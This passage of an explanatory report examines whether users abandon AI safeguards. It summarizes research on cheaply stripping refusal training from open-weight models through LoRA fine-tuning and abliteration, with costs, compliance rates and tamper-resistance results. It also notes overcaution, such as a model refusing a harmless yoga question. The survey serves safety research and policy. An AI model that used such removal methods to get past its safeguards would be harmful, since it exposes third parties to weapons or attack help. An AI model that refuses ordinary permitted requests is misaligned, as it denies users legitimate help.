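# Demand for unrestricted AI models and the cheap removal of safeguards from open weights

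## The claim that users will abandon costly safeguards

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, so a chatbot will normally decline to help build a bomb. It may also decline to write a novelist's murder scene or answer a nurse's question about overdoses, and some users look for a model that refuses less, or never. According to an older argument in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, competition will erode a safety measure if users find it burdensome and a rival offers much the same product without it. Models without refusals are probably the closest thing to a real-world test of this erosion claim.

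### Models, safeguards and ways around them

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. They first train it on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that is good at continuing a passage but poor at doing what a person asks. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3's answers 85% of the time. They even preferred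 a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Safety training uses the same methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It is one kind of safeguard, which is any measure that limits what a model will do for a user. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them.

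How a user can bypass safeguards depends mostly on who holds the model's trained parameters, or weights. Users of a closed model can reach it only through the developer's service, without access to the weights. They can still try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse, but this leaves the weights unchanged and the developer can respond. Ouyang and colleagues list several ways to do so, including restricting what customers may use the model for, monitoring for misuse, cutting off abusers and capping the volume of use. They also note that these controls reduce transparency and give more power to the company that decides what is allowed.

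An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, and its developer does not control the copies. The downloaded weights retain the effects of safety training, but whoever has them can undo it. Fine-tuning can teach a model to stop refusing, much as it taught the model to refuse. A cheap form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Abliteration edits the weights directly, without training, to suppress the tendency to refuse. These methods produce an unrestricted model, one that rarely refuses, which its makers usually call "uncensored". Researchers measure the effect by the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights.

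### Where the claim comes from

The claim that users will abandon costly safeguards rests on the idea of an alignment tax, which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. For a user, this is the capability, money or time they give up by choosing the safer system. The entry credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on InstructGPT, with distinguishing between finding ways to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it. Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) covers research aimed at reducing it.

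The size of the tax matters so much because developers compete. Suppose every developer agrees to deploy only systems it can keep under control, and those systems are somewhat less capable. Each developer can then gain an advantage by cheating. If the technology is powerful enough, a few cheaters may overtake the honest majority. If safe systems are about as useful as unsafe ones, developers have no temptation to cheat.

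The claim that users will abandon safeguards that reduce performance is an argument about incentives, made before there was a market. The first papers to measure the performance lost to alignment made more modest claims than later retellings suggest. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a general concern that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models", but that sentence makes no prediction about customers. Askell and colleagues tested the concern by comparing their models' scores with and without a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the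 prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Large models therefore lost almost no performance, but the intervention was very light, and none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing anything. Askell and colleagues caution that stronger interventions could still reduce performance.

InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid this loss, which they call a tax, because it "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable on ...". They later predict that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

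The tax in these sentences means lost test scores, not refusals. InstructGPT hardly refused. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they mostly follow instructions even where harm could result, and they leave training a model to refuse for later work. Nobody in the study abandoned an aligned model, and the incentive to do so was small in this case. Mixing some of the original training text back into the process recovered most of the lost performance, although translation and two reading tests still lagged. The final training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a unit of total calculation), under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

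Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, took the argument into the market. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates a performance tax (the aligned model does some things worse), a development tax (staff, computing and human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). His rough guess was that InstructGPT's development cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3's had. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time he wrote, his team could do it in three. Those burdens fall on the developer. What a customer notices is the performance tax, and Leike proposes measuring it as extra computing. If the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned rival, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the bill is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3 times the original, a tax of 30%. (Leike's essay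 has 40%, a slip that a reader of Leike's post on LessWrong caught.)

When a safeguard weakens one of a model's abilities, customers who care about that ability have a reason to move to a competitor with an equally capable but less aligned model. Switching between models sold over the internet is easy, so Leike thinks "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive". He says companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear significant taxes if nobody enforces alignment standards on all of them, a condition that people who repeat the argument tend to omit.

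Leike offers two pieces of market evidence, and they point in different directions. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious limits that got in the way of some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer limits and were more widely adopted. Leike calls this "only correlation", since the products differed in several other respects. But most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, because base models are hard to get useful work out of. Alignment made the model more appealing to customers, so the performance tax was negative. However, he notes that this preference doesn't account for content restrictions, and a model that refuses legitimate requests may carry a further tax. In 2022, the claim that users will abandon models over refusals therefore rested on one confounded comparison.

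The agreement among these sources is weaker support than it looks. Christiano, Askell and Leike all co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and one circle of researchers reasoning alike provides less support than several separate findings would. Their statements also mostly concern whether developers will *adopt* a burdensome technique, whereas erosion means that developers drop a measure they already have. By then, much of the development work and delay is behind them, so the pressure to drop the measure has to come mostly from the continuing burden on users.

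### Four links

As a whole the claim is too loose to test. It comes apart into four statements that evidence can bear on separately:

1. Many users want fewer limits than the leading products impose.
2. Removing the limits is cheap.
3. The changed model is nearly as good as what the user would otherwise have used.
4. Developers loosen their own limits in response.

Evidence of demand comes from downloads, usage logs, prices and what people say in the communities where they trade these models. But that demand could come from a small, vocal group, or from people who want an occasional refusal lifted and otherwise like the product they have. The cost of removal is the easiest of the four to establish, since researchers can remove a safeguard themselves and report what they spent. Judging quality requires a comparison with the right rival, which is harder than it sounds. Companies decide how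 to respond, and they rarely publish all their reasons.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The most interesting case is probably that users want fewer limits, get them cheaply and lose little by it, but developers still don't weaken their safeguards. Leike's wording allows for this, because he writes of aligned models losing market share, which can happen while they keep every safeguard. A market for safeguarded models would then exist alongside one for unsafeguarded models.

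Users could also abandon costly safeguards even if removing them were not cheap, because a competitor can release a model with fewer limits from the start, as Leike thought Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had done. With open weights, users no longer have to wait for a competitor, since any user with some skill can supply the alternative.

### When a user switches

A simple inequality shows how the demand, cost and quality statements fit together. A user leaves the safeguarded model when

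V > R/n + Q + H

Here V is what the blocked requests are worth to the user over some period, say a year. R is the one-off cost of removing the safeguards, and n is the number of people who share the modified model. Q is the value the user loses because the modified model is worse than the best safeguarded one. H is the cost of running the modified model, whether in hardware, setup time or hosting fees. V, R, Q and H are in dollars.

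In a hypothetical example, suppose removing a model's safeguards costs $200 and 10,000 people use the result, so the cost is two cents per person. A novelist who relies on a chatbot for much of her work occasionally runs into refusals, while a hobbyist who uses one for interactive fiction runs into them constantly.

| Invented user | V | R/n | Q | H | Total cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
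| Novelist | $150 | $0.02 | $400 | $100 | $500.02 | Stays |
| Hobbyist | $60 | $0.02 | $20 | $15 | $35.02 | Leaves |

Neither decision would change if removal were free or a hundred times more expensive, since $20,000 split among 10,000 people is only $2 each. The hobbyist would decide against switching only if R exceeded 10,000 × ($60 − $35), or $250,000. Halving Q and H for the novelist, however, would bring her total down to about $250 and put her within reach of switching. A very low removal cost therefore matters less than it seems to, because once people can share the modified model, nearly all the resistance to switching comes from lost quality and inconvenience.

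If n is 1, everything changes. A hobbyist who had to pay the whole $200 alone would never bother.

Users don't actually share the removal cost. One person pays R and posts the model for free, so for everyone else the condition becomes V > Q + H. The person who pays needs a motive of their own, such as curiosity, standing among peers, conviction or a business. Tamper resistance can therefore succeed even when the average cost per user is low. A safeguard that costs $250,000 to remove might hold because no single person will pay that much, even if 10,000 people would each have paid $25.

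Q combines the damage that removal does to a model with the gap between that open-weight model and the best closed one. An experiment that compares a model before and after removal measures only the damage, and the gap may be larger. Q also assumes that the user moves all their work to the unrestricted model, but the novelist can keep the safeguarded model for ordinary work and send only the blocked requests elsewhere. If the weaker model's answers to those requests are worth $120 to her and running it costs $100, she comes out $20 ahead without giving up the better model. Her original supplier loses nothing, because it was not answering those requests and she still pays her subscription. Heavy use of unrestricted models can therefore put very little commercial pressure on anyone's safeguards.

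### When a developer gives way

A developer gains by loosening a limit when the revenue it keeps by doing so exceeds the added legal, investor and reputational costs.

In another invented case, a company has a million subscribers who each pay $240 a year. If 1% of them would leave over refusals, loosening the safeguards saves $2.4 million a year. If loosening also adds a 2% yearly chance of a $200 million legal loss, the expected cost is $4 million a year, so the company keeps the safeguards even before counting the cost of investor reaction or bad press. If 5% would leave, loosening saves $12 million, and the company does it unless those further costs exceed $8 million. Whether the pressure favors loosening therefore depends on the share of customers who would actually leave and the probability of a very expensive incident, and outsiders can seldom observe either.

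The revenue figure should also account for the loss of customers who would leave if a company loosened its safeguards. A bank, for example, wants a public chatbot that will not embarrass it. Contractors in the study by Ouyang and colleagues judged InstructGPT's answers more appropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3's, so some restraint is part of what such buyers pay for. Leike's condition about enforced standards also matters here, because a rule that binds every company raises the legal cost of loosening for all of them and leaves dissatisfied customers with fewer companies to move to. Such a rule has much less effect on models that customers have already downloaded.

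A company can loosen its safeguards by no longer refusing nurses and novelists while still refusing bomb-makers, which lowers V for most users and puts nobody at risk. It can also loosen them by giving up some of the protection. Both changes look like a retreat in a headline, and both may raise a compliance rate if the test questions are carelessly chosen, but only giving up protection is the erosion that worried Leike and the others.

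### Serving the user and protecting other people

This report has so far used "alignment" for two things that users have good reason to treat differently. Christiano's 2020 talk is about intent alignment, which means that a system is trying to do what people want it to do. Askell and colleagues use a broader standard, under which an aligned assistant is helpful, honest and harmless, and they ask what happens when those aims conflict. Some conflicts are within one person's interests, as when an honest answer will hurt the user's feelings. Others are between people, and their example is someone who wants help building a bomb to use against others. An assistant cannot fully serve both that user and the potential victims, and when it refuses, it protects people who are not in the conversation.

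Users benefit when a model is trained to serve them. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have kept to a supplied text (21% against 41%), and it followed explicit constraints more reliably. But a limit that protects other people burdens the user for the benefit of strangers. Pollution control usually works the same way, and few economists would expect consumers to pay for it voluntarily.

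Somebody who removes a model's refusals may still want everything else that fine-tuning gave it. In 2022, anyone who rejected alignment altogether could easily use a base model, but most of OpenAI's customers preferred aligned models. An unrestricted model that faithfully carries out a harmful instruction does fairly well on intent alignment towards its user. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more generally that a realistic intervention can promote alignment under one concept of it and be counterproductive under another.

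Users may not distinguish refusals from other safety work. In a reply on the EA Forum, Stephen Casper quotes Christiano's worry that companies will use alignment techniques to build "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people frustrated with these systems will turn against alignment itself. Casper does not dispute that prediction, though he objects to treating work on existential safety as separate from present-day applications. If they are right, frustration with refusals could reduce support for other safety work, even though it does not weaken the technical case for that work.

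The popularity of unrestricted models is good evidence about how users treat safeguards that inconvenience them and mainly benefit others, but poor evidence about how they treat safeguards that make a system do what its owner meant. Many safeguards fall between these two kinds. A refusal to give advice on self-harm, for example, protects the same user it frustrates. Extra checks on a powerful AI agent might slow it down for its owner while mostly protecting bystanders, in which case the owner would be in much the same position as a user who meets a refusal today. But an owner would pay extra for a check that stopped the same agent from misreading its instructions and emptying the owner's bank account.

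## Experiments on removing safety training from open models

The developer of an open-weight model has already paid for the training that makes it useful, so anyone who wants to remove its refusals only has to change how it responds to one class of requests. Even the developer's own fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training, as OpenAI's small computing bill for InstructGPT showed. Removing refusals costs far less, and researchers have been publishing what they spent on it since 2023.

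### Why removal costs so little

Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every number in them, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA trains only its add-on, which for each matrix is the product of two long, thin matrices.

A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds 67,108,864 numbers. A rank-8 LoRA add-on for it consists of two smaller matrices, one of 8,192 by 8 and one of 8 by 8,192. Each holds 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.2% of the original. The amount of computation doesn't fall by the same factor, because the computer still has to run the whole model on every training example. But the memory requirement drops enough for one rented processor to fine-tune a large model. The add-on is also a small file that people can download and attach to their own copy of the model. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently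 Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) compares this to installing a plug-in.

The savings come with a limitation, because a rank-8 correction can change a matrix's output in only eight independent directions. That would make it harder to teach a model a new language. But eight directions are more than enough to remove refusal if the model represents it in a simple way, and there is good evidence that it does.

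At each step, a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers. A "direction" is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models largely stopped refusing when this direction was erased, and refused even harmless requests when it was added. For example, when asked about the physical benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. It cost less than $5 of computing to erase the direction permanently from the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, and this method was the origin of abliteration.

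The edit's results vary more than the paper's title suggests. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, edited versions of Alibaba's Qwen models complied with 75 to 84%, while an edited Llama 2 70B complied with 4% under one test condition and 63% under another. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and concede that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

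Later work shows that describing refusal as "a single direction" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them produces much the same behavior. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, report that in the largest models refusal is spread across many layers. Even so, someone trying to remove refusal needs to target only a handful of directions among thousands.

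Hadetskyi and colleagues at the security company Cracken AI summarize a complementary explanation from Xiangyu Qi and others. Qi and his co-authors call current safety training "shallow" because it mostly affects the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. If the opening changes, the model can draw on everything it learned before safety training. They argue that deeper training would make a model more robust.

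Both explanations imply that safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place and changes whether the model uses it. Someone who removes the refusals therefore doesn't need to teach the model that knowledge.

### The first experiments

Llama 2-Chat 70B, from Meta, was the most capable open-weight model when it came out in 2023, and Meta had put heavy effort into its safety training. Lermen and colleagues undid that training with LoRA for less than $200, which covered the training examples and the rental of one processor. They gave both versions 783 harmful requests in seven categories. The original refused 744 (95%) and the modified model refused 5 (0.6%). The modified model also became willing to answer questions involving copyright, a topic the training examples had not covered. With those 103 questions included, its refusal rate was 1.9%.

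A low refusal rate shows that a model has stopped declining requests, but its answers may be nonsense. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 answers, but mainly to catch refusals that their software had missed.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used a stricter measure in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful instructions based on the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and they counted the share that got a 5. Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 7B on 50 harmful examples raised that share from 0.3% to 80.3%.

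Qi and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. OpenAI kept the weights private but sold a service that fine-tuned the model on a customer's examples. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 1.8% to 88.8%. Keeping the weights private did not protect the safeguards, because OpenAI's service changed the weights for the customer. OpenAI could still respond because it controlled the model, and the researchers told the company their findings before publishing.

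Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of harmless instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2-Chat 7B. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. The models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or practice at being helpful may make them less likely to refuse. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share only to about 20%.

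A company that adapts an open model to answer billing questions can weaken its refusals without intending to or noticing, so a model with weak refusals isn't proof of demand for one.

### Nine kinds of tampering with 21 models

The early experiments covered only a few models and methods, so other models might still resist tampering, or developers might be able to train a model to resist it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Two were harmless fine-tuning like that studied by Qi and colleagues, and six were fine-tuning on harmful material. The ninth disturbed the model's internal representations while it ran, without changing the weights. They made 40 attempts at each combination of model and method, 7,560 in total, and kept the most harmful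 result for each combination.

They accepted a result only if the model remained useful. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, could fall by no more than 10% of its original value, so a model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5% afterwards. Without that limit, the figures would have exaggerated the danger, because the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful fell from 59% to 18% on the exam and would be of little use to criminals or anyone else.

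The harmfulness score, called StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. An AI grader judges whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. A model that answered every request a little vaguely could average 0.74, so that score does not mean that a model answered 74% of the requests. The grader also does not check whether harmful advice would work.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. These are the best results from trying every method many times, but a less persistent person would not do much worse, because the average scores for the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning were between 0.76 and 0.84. Some models also had few safeguards to remove. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any tampering.

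Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The ordinary version had a worst-case score of 0.88, and one of the defended versions reached 0.87. The best defended version, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR still reached only 24% when Hossain and colleagues regraded the answers to allow for this. A developer who adopted this defense would lose roughly half of the model's measured ability, and people could still make the model harmful.

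Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses to three 8-billion-parameter models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

The main sweep covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A follow-up tested one or two methods on two larger models. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and 0.88, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, so the larger models were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones from the same families. All of these tests concern refusals, and they don't cover models that never learned dangerous material because their developers filtered it out of the training data.

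### What removal costs in ability

Removing safety training cheaply would matter little if it ruined the model. Most experiments measure only how much the removal damages the model and leave out any gap between the original open-weight model and the best closed one.

Several groups have tested models before and after removing their safety training. Arditi, Lermen and Hadetskyi, each with colleagues, mostly used MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes a similar check on six models. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, added GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, had an AI grader rate written answers to harmless trivia questions.

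| Source | Models | Method | Test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Fine-tuning | MMLU | +1 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Five models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | Abliteration | MMLU | −1.4 to +0.1 |
| Arditi and colleagues | The same five | Abliteration | TruthfulQA | −3.5 to −1.0 |
| *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* | Six models, 8 to 32 billion | Abliteration | MMLU | −2.1 to +0.7 |
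| Hadetskyi and colleagues | 24 models, 0.6 billion to 1 trillion | Abliteration | MMLU | −2.8 at worst |
| Young | Models of 7 to 14 billion | Abliteration | GSM8K | −18.8 to +1.5 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama 3, 1 to 405 billion | Fine-tuning | Written answers | Typically −30 to −10 |

Removing safety training hardly changes MMLU scores, but the test may not reveal much damage because each question requires only a one-letter answer. A math problem requires a chain of correct steps, and Young suggests that a small disturbance early in the chain can ruin all the later steps. The worst case in his comparison lost more than a quarter of its original math score. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning left multiple-choice accuracy intact but made written answers worse.

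Neither loss is inevitable. Two of the abliteration programs that Young tested changed math scores by less than 0.3 points on average. Dombrowski and colleagues found that abliterated models wrote about as well as the originals, and that fine-tuning did less damage to larger models. When people share edited models, the quality of the best edit matters more than the average, provided users can tell which one is best.

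TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is the only benchmark on which all five of Arditi and colleagues' models got worse. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, so a model that has become less likely to refuse requests may also be less likely to reject false premises.

The flat MMLU scores also suggest that refusals were not lowering the models' general performance, because removing them mostly didn't raise the scores. The performance tax that Leike worried about seems to be close to zero here, at least for whatever part of safety training these edits undo. Users who switch to an unrestricted model get answers to requests the original refused, but little other benefit.

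#### Changes that ability tests miss

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested abliteration for side effects on a task that models had no reason to refuse. He gave two models and their abliterated versions identical briefings on 60 Polish companies and asked whether each share price would rise or fall in the coming week, collecting 21,600 decisions. The abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen.

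The models still followed instructions almost as well as before, and none of them could predict the market. The sample was small, with only two models abliterated by the same maker, and Fafuła chose the list of doubt words only after the experiment had begun. But the increase in optimism was large, and he had predicted it. A user who wanted the same assistant without the refusals would get a somewhat different adviser and could not easily tell.

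#### Dangerous knowledge and the gap with closed models

Dombrowski and colleagues studied how much dangerous help a model could give once its safeguards were removed. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but modified versions complied with as many as 95%. To estimate a model's effective danger, they multiplied its compliance rate by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related science.

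For the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. If removing safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both of those models, the score (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would rise by 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.50, for the small model and by 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, for the large one. Removing safeguards therefore exposes more as models improve. The score is a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can know the science behind a weapon and still give poor advice about making one.

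OpenAI ran the most expensive test of this kind on its own model before releasing the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

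The released model scored zero on one written biology test because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above human experts. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on only one of the company's own biology tests, by a single point, but roughly matched o3 on a set of outside tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers concluded the modified model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

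The study is unusual in comparing an unrestricted open-weight model with a strong closed one. The comparison was fair for dangerous uses because the version of o3 tested also did not refuse. In 2025 the gap between the two in these fields was therefore modest, and a rich attacker could close some of it. The study is less reassuring than its conclusion because OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and because the result depended on how capable that model was, so it is not evidence about the stronger open-weight models released since.

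Making a model more willing to comply with unsafe requests also doesn't give it the skill to carry them out. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on a set of security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Newer and larger models

Young tested whether newer models better resist abliteration, which developers have known about since 2024, by comparing an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. He gave every model the same limited search for a good edit, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused. From the older release to the newer one, the change in refusal rate ranged from a 1-percentage-point drop to a 37-point rise after the standard kind of abliteration, and from a 26-point drop to a 34-point rise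 after a more recent kind. Only one increase, in the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

Some newer models are harder to modify and others are not, so there is no general trend to credit to any of these developers. Because Young limited the search, someone who keeps trying may still be able to modify a model that resisted for the length of the experiment.

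Hadetskyi and colleagues found differences just as large when they applied one standard edit to 24 models. Some models lost their refusals on every subject, while Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, hardly changed. Size did not predict the outcome, and the type of safety training and the model's internal design were more useful for that. Hadetskyi and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which may still remove refusals from a model that resists one form of abliteration.

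The most important model in their experiments was Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They wanted it to help with hacking, which their company does under contract for clients, while still refusing other harmful requests. On their own test, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. The model still refused every request for explicit content and 75% of requests about violence. On requests from public tests, the drop was much smaller, from 88% to 51%. They also report that other people had already published "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 that refused at most 20% of requests on any subject.

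Their software counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", a crude method. Young cites a comparison with human judgments in which phrase-matching scored 0.37, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge he used scored 0.61. Small differences between models in any of these experiments therefore deserve little weight, but measurement errors can't explain a fall from 95% to under 1%.

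#### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet, compared unrestricted models with ordinary ones in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single question with no jailbreak and no second attempt. Two of the models were unrestricted versions that outsiders had made and published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

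Those two figures are what one would expect from the earlier experiments, but the results for the other models are more surprising. Across all 27 models, only 57% of answers were full refusals, and another 15% warned about the danger and then gave the information anyway. If every model answered the same number of requests, the 25 models other than the two unrestricted ones fully refused about 61%, so those two lowered the overall figure only slightly. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about subjects such as planning and avoiding detection.

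For many of these requests, a would-be terrorist gains little from an unrestricted model, because an ordinary one already answers. The two kinds of model differ most on the subjects developers have guarded most carefully. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organization's list, and the two unrestricted models it tested can't represent all the others in circulation.

#### Whether size is a barrier

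Tech Against Terrorism argues that guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model, and that a very large model is protected only by the difficulty of running it. Its example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026. Few people could run it at home, but they won't need to once someone with enough hardware offers an unrestricted version as an online service.

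The cost of removal supports this view. Hadetskyi and colleagues used about 600 processor-hours for their entire study of 24 models, including Kimi K2, or about $2,400 at an assumed price of $4 an hour. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't run their own software on the 405-billion-parameter Llama with their eight processors, so they wrote separate code and fine-tuned a compressed copy. The model's size required some extra engineering and prevented them from using one of their two methods.

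Running the model afterwards costs more. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. The eight-processor machine that Hadetskyi and colleagues used had 1.1 terabytes, so a host would need three of them. If each machine rents for $30 an hour, the three cost about $65,000 a month, which almost no individual would pay. But 10,000 subscribers could cover that at $6.50 each, if the machines could handle the demand.

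A logistical barrier can still provide some protection. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop has no supplier to cut them off. But an online service has an operator, a hosting company and a way of taking payment, and each gives the authorities somebody to pursue. Tech Against Terrorism replies that the operator could choose a permissive country. That is plausible, but the danger would then depend on law enforcement and business conditions as well as on the weights.

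Few published experiments have tried to remove safety training from models near a trillion parameters. They cover Kimi K2 and a few models of several hundred billion parameters, and some succeeded while others failed. Nobody had publicly tested removal on Kimi K3 when its weights came out. The model may have had little safety training to remove, since British and American government evaluators found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write software exploits.

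Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before they release weights and to publish the results. It says it knows of no major release that came with a test of resistance to abliteration. OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues reported that further training removed the model's refusals. OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that the model's abilities, rather than its refusals, limited the harm it could do.

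### Whether anyone wants the result

These experiments show how much it costs to supply an unrestricted model. Lermen and colleagues kept their modified Llama 2 private, and OpenAI did the same with its modified gpt-oss, so neither model had any users. Even if removing the safeguards costs only $5, there may be no demand for the resulting model.

The test requests are also a poor guide to what users want. Researchers pick requests that models are supposed to refuse, so the lists are full of questions about weapons, fraud and cyberattacks. They rarely include a novelist asking for help with a murder scene or a nurse asking about overdoses. If a model's compliance on such a list rises from 5% to 95%, it may become far more useful to the novelist and the nurse or no more useful at all, depending on how often the original model refused them.

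Hadetskyi and colleagues are an exception because they wanted to use the model they made. They say their project came directly from the need of their company, Cracken AI, for an AI system that would assist with authorized hacking, and they tried to keep the model's other refusals in place. Cracken AI is one firm with specialized work and the skill to modify a trillion-parameter model itself. Laboratory experiments cannot measure how many people without that skill would look for a model someone else had modified.

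## Counts of modified models and the software built on them

People who want an unrestricted model rarely need to make one, because others have already published thousands on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download open-weight models. The site is searchable and shows download counts for most models, so researchers can use it to estimate both supply and demand. They have produced three large counts of unrestricted models from this data, two of which imply download totals that differ by a factor of four.

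### Three counts

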